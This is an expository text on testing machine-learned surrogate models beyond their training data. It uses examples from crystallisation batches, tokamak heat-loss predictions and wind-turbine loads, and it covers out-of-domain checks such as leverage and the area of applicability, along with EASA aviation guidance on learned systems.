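When there are very few groups of data, each group can serve in turn as the outer test set. Villumsen, Huusom and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Extrapolation of Modular Hybrid Process Models for Pilot-Scale Batch Separation Processes*, using seven batches from a tank that evaporates water from citric acid until crystals form. They withheld one batch for testing and used the other six for tuning, with each of the six serving once as the validation batch. They then retrained the selected version on all six, tested it on the withheld batch, and repeated the process for every batch. Tuning takes $7 \times 6 = 42$ training runs for each combination of settings, so ten combinations take 420.

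The models predict how the temperature and mass of the solution change over time. Some are physical equations, some are neural networks, and the rest combine the two. The table gives 100 times the average loss, which combines the errors in temperature and mass. The last column also shows the standard deviation between batches.

| Model | Loss on training batches | Loss on withheld batch |
|---|---|---|
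| Physical equations | 2.77 | 3.32 ± 1.01 |
| Equations with linear corrections | 1.85 | 1.88 ± 0.61 |
| Equations with neural-network corrections | 1.79 | 2.27 ± 1.96 |
| Neural network in place of both main terms | 1.20 | 2.91 ± 2.77 |
| Equations with learned physical properties | 2.33 | 13.4 ± 2.49 |

The model that uses a neural network for both the evaporation rate and the heat supply had the lowest training loss but was third best on withheld batches. Linear corrections did best on those batches, with almost the same loss as in training.

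The linear corrections outperformed the neural-network corrections, but the difference is small compared with the variation between batches, and seven batches are too few to establish it firmly. The network's larger spread matters more in practice, because an operator has to rely on the prediction for a single batch. The linear corrections also modestly improved predictions of when crystals would form, with a typical error of 6.7 minutes, compared with 8.6 for the physical equations alone.

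Villumsen and colleagues call this a test of extrapolation, but some withheld batches may lie within the range of the other six. Separate results for the most unusual batches would therefore be more informative. If developers use these outer scores to choose the type of model, the chosen model's score will be slightly too optimistic. To avoid this, they would have to make that choice in the inner loop too.

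### What the final refit leaves untested

The deployed surrogate differs from the one the developers tested. After step 7 of the turbine procedure, it has training data at 24 metres per second and should be more accurate there than the outer test suggested. But no withheld data remain to test it beyond its new edge. If a designer later asks about 28 metres per second, the best evidence is the error at 24 for a model trained up to 20. Using that figure assumes that extrapolating from 24 to 28 is no harder than extrapolating from 20 to 24.

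The refit can also go wrong by chance. Wang and colleagues repeated their whole procedure ten times, with new random splits and new starting values for the networks. A network trained without the power law had an average $R^2$ of −7.7 on tokamaks with strong magnetic fields, but one run scored below −54 and the other nine averaged about −2.5. Developers who refit such a model only once can't tell whether their version is unusually bad.

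Developers can reduce this risk by training the final surrogate several times and comparing the predictions near the edge. Large differences are a warning, but agreement doesn't prove that the predictions are right. A better check is to run a few new simulations after the refit, at conditions that designers ask about. Developers can also skip step 7 and release the model from step 5. Its test scores apply directly, but it wasn't trained on any data at the highest wind speed.

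### A report with three errors

Roohi recommends reporting three errors, for the interior, extreme parameter values and new geometries. These errors can differ widely. In the surrogates that Roohi's own group developed, the extrapolation error is routinely several times the interior error.

The table gives the tokamak results in this format, with $R^2$ averaged over ten repetitions. The "network" column is for the model trained without the power law, and the last column is for the power law with a network correction.

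| Part of the report | Test data | Power law | Network | Power law and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior | Random measurements | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Extrapolation | High plasma density | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Extrapolation | High heating power | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Extrapolation | High current | 0.62 | −0.75 | 0.65 |
| Extrapolation | Large machines | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Extrapolation | Strong magnetic field | 0.78 | −7.67 | 0.44 |
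| New geometry | Spherical tokamaks | −0.34 | negative | −1.40 |

Only the extrapolation scores give a reason to prefer the corrected power law to the network, but it is a strong one. They also show that neither model is reliable for strong magnetic fields, where the plain power law did best. None of the models could predict the spherical tokamaks, which are more compact and whose heat losses depend differently on current and magnetic field. Wang and colleagues attribute that failure to physics missing from the training data.

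This comparison doesn't show how much the inner edge helped. Every model with a correction used it for tuning, while the plain network had no hyperparameters to tune.

Extrapolation in one parameter is also hard to separate from a change in geometry. Of the 86 measurements with strong magnetic fields, 82 come from a single machine, and 100 of the 120 from large machines come from another. Those tests therefore also measure transfer to a particular machine, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

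Roohi's checklist also includes a comparison with the strongest alternative that needs little computation. For strong magnetic fields, the corrected power law looks like a large improvement over the network but not over the simple formula. The checklist also covers random noise in the training data. If two simulations of the same case differ by 3 per cent, a surrogate error of 1 per cent may mean only that the surrogate has reproduced the noise of one run. Roohi recommends repeating the simulation before treating such a low error as physical accuracy.

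### Checks on each new input

A test report describes average errors, but a designer has to decide whether to trust one particular prediction. Software can compare each new input with the training data and issue a warning or refuse to answer. For linear regression, a standard measure is leverage:

$$h(x) = x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x$$

Each row of $X$ contains the inputs of one training case, preceded by a 1 for the intercept, and $x$ is the new case in the same form. If the linear model is correct and the noise in the outputs has variance $\sigma^2$, the fitted value at $x$ has variance $\sigma^2 h(x)$.

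Suppose developers fit a straight line to two simulations, at wind speeds of 10 and 20 metres per second. The formula then reduces to

$$h(w) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{(w-15)^2}{50}$$

The leverage is 1 at both training speeds. *Statistical Details for Extrapolation Control Metrics* (2025), from the manual for the statistics program JMP, gives two possible limits. By default, these are the largest leverage in the training data and three times the average, which here are 1 and 3.

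| Wind speed (m/s) | Leverage | Flagged with limit 1? | Flagged with limit 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.5 | no | no |
| 20 | 1.0 | no | no |
| 25 | 2.5 | yes | no |
| 28 | 3.9 | yes | yes |

Only one of the two limits flags 25 metres per second, although that speed is well outside the data. Leverage is lowest at 15, in the middle of the gap between the two simulations, so it cannot detect a hole in the training data. It also cannot show whether a straight line is the right model, because its formula does not use the outputs.

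The area of applicability, which Meyer and Pebesma introduced in 2021, uses the distance to the nearest training point and can therefore detect holes. *Bounded Outcome Risk Guard for Model Evaluation* (2026), the manual of a package for the programming language R, includes it among its tools. Developers first scale the inputs and usually give more weight to those that matter most to the model. They then calculate a dissimilarity index:

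$$DI(x) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest training point}}{\text{average distance between training points}}$$

The developers set the limit by cross-validation. For each training point, they calculate the same index using only points from other folds. The highest value, excluding outliers, becomes the limit for new inputs.

The split therefore affects which inputs the surrogate will accept. In the earlier example, with training speeds of 4 to 7 and 12 to 15 metres per second, withholding one speed at a time gives test distances of 1. The surrogate would accept new speeds of 8 and 11 but reject 9 and 10, which are 2 away from the data. Withholding pairs gives distances of up to 2, so it would accept all four, but the estimated error rises from 2 to 3 per cent. Developers should use the same split for the error estimate and the limit, so that the surrogate accepts no inputs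 much farther from its data than those in the test.

Shah (2021), in *Competence region estimation for black-box surrogate models*, uses accuracy instead of distance to define a surrogate's competence region, the set of inputs for which it performs as well as its users require. This suits a company that uses another firm's surrogate without access to the confidential training data. If the user can run the simulator freely, Shah proposes estimating the region with an algorithm inspired by trust-region optimisation. Trust-region methods rely on an approximate model only within a limited distance, which they increase when the model's predictions prove accurate and reduce when they do not.

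Users who can run only a few simulations have to estimate the region from limited evidence. If they can run none, Shah suggests using the surrogate's uncertainty estimates. This is the weakest option, because outside the training data the surrogate's uncertainty intervals often contain far too few of the true values.

### Do these checks catch real errors?

The evidence for screening out unfamiliar cases is mixed. In a simulated mapping study, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer got better error estimates when they excluded predictions that were too unlike the test cases. But in Zhang's droplet experiments, a simple range check would have accepted every row with the withheld surfactant, even though the errors there were much larger.

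Wang and colleagues tested a gradual version of such a check. Their "gate" multiplies the network's correction by

$$g(x) = e^{-\rho\, d^2(x)/9}$$

Here $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the average of the training data, allowing for the spread and correlations of the nine inputs. Far from the data, the correction fades and the prediction returns to the power law. For an average training point, $d^2/9$ is about 1, so with $\rho = 0.5$ the gate keeps 61 per cent of the correction. When $d^2/9$ is 4, it keeps 14 per cent. The researchers chose $\rho$ on the inner edge.

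| Withheld measurements | $R^2$ without gate | $R^2$ with gate | Power law alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong magnetic field | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| High current | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Large machines | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

For strong magnetic fields, the gate improved nine of the ten repetitions, though the result was still slightly worse than ignoring the network. For large machines, the gate suppressed useful corrections. The inner edge had favoured strong damping there too, so it was a poor guide to the outer regime.

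Distance hardly predicted which individual corrections would do harm. For strong magnetic fields, corrections worsened the power law's prediction for 74 per cent of the nearest fifth of the withheld measurements and 84 per cent of the farthest fifth. A warning based on distance would have missed most of the harmful corrections in the nearest group unless it flagged nearly everything. For large machines, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was 0.01.

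Developers can measure how well a check works by applying it to the withheld regimes. Suppose 40 of 200 test predictions have unacceptable errors, and the check flags 60 predictions, including 30 of those 40. It catches three quarters of the bad predictions and lowers their share among the accepted ones from 20 per cent to about 7. This requires 60 extra simulations, half of them unnecessary. If the check flags good and bad predictions at the same rate, it only reduces how often people can use the surrogate.

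### What aviation guidance asks for

Aviation regulators are developing detailed guidance on learned models, though much of it is still in draft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) summarised its approach in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific regulators. Under this approach, applicants should provide evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its "declared operational domain". EASA suggests that authorities ask where that domain ends, what the system should not be used for, and whether the validation covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. It also suggests they ask how the operator will detect changes in the data or declining performance after deployment.

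A random split alone would rarely show how well a surrogate performs near the edge of its training data. A developer could address this better by reporting errors separately for each regime and adding a run-time check that enforces the declared limits. The paper doesn't prescribe a particular split.

EASA's guidance leaves much of the detail to developers. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that it says little about how to derive the "operational design domain" of a learned component from the operational domain of the whole system. For a turbine surrogate, this would mean translating "normal operation at this site" into ranges and combinations of wind, waves and tower dimensions.

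In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, it opened a ten-week consultation on the third issue of its technical guidance, which it describes as the last planned under its current roadmap. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is moving towards requirements specific to each area of aviation.

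The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are also writing a joint standard for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, they were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), while EUROCAE's list of deliverables gives a target of 31 December 2026.

EASA's treatment of tools may be the part of its approach most relevant to surrogates used in design. A tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. If they rely on an output in safety-related work without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. So a surrogate that only suggests wing shapes for full simulation might not need qualification, but one whose predicted loads go straight into a safety calculation would need it.
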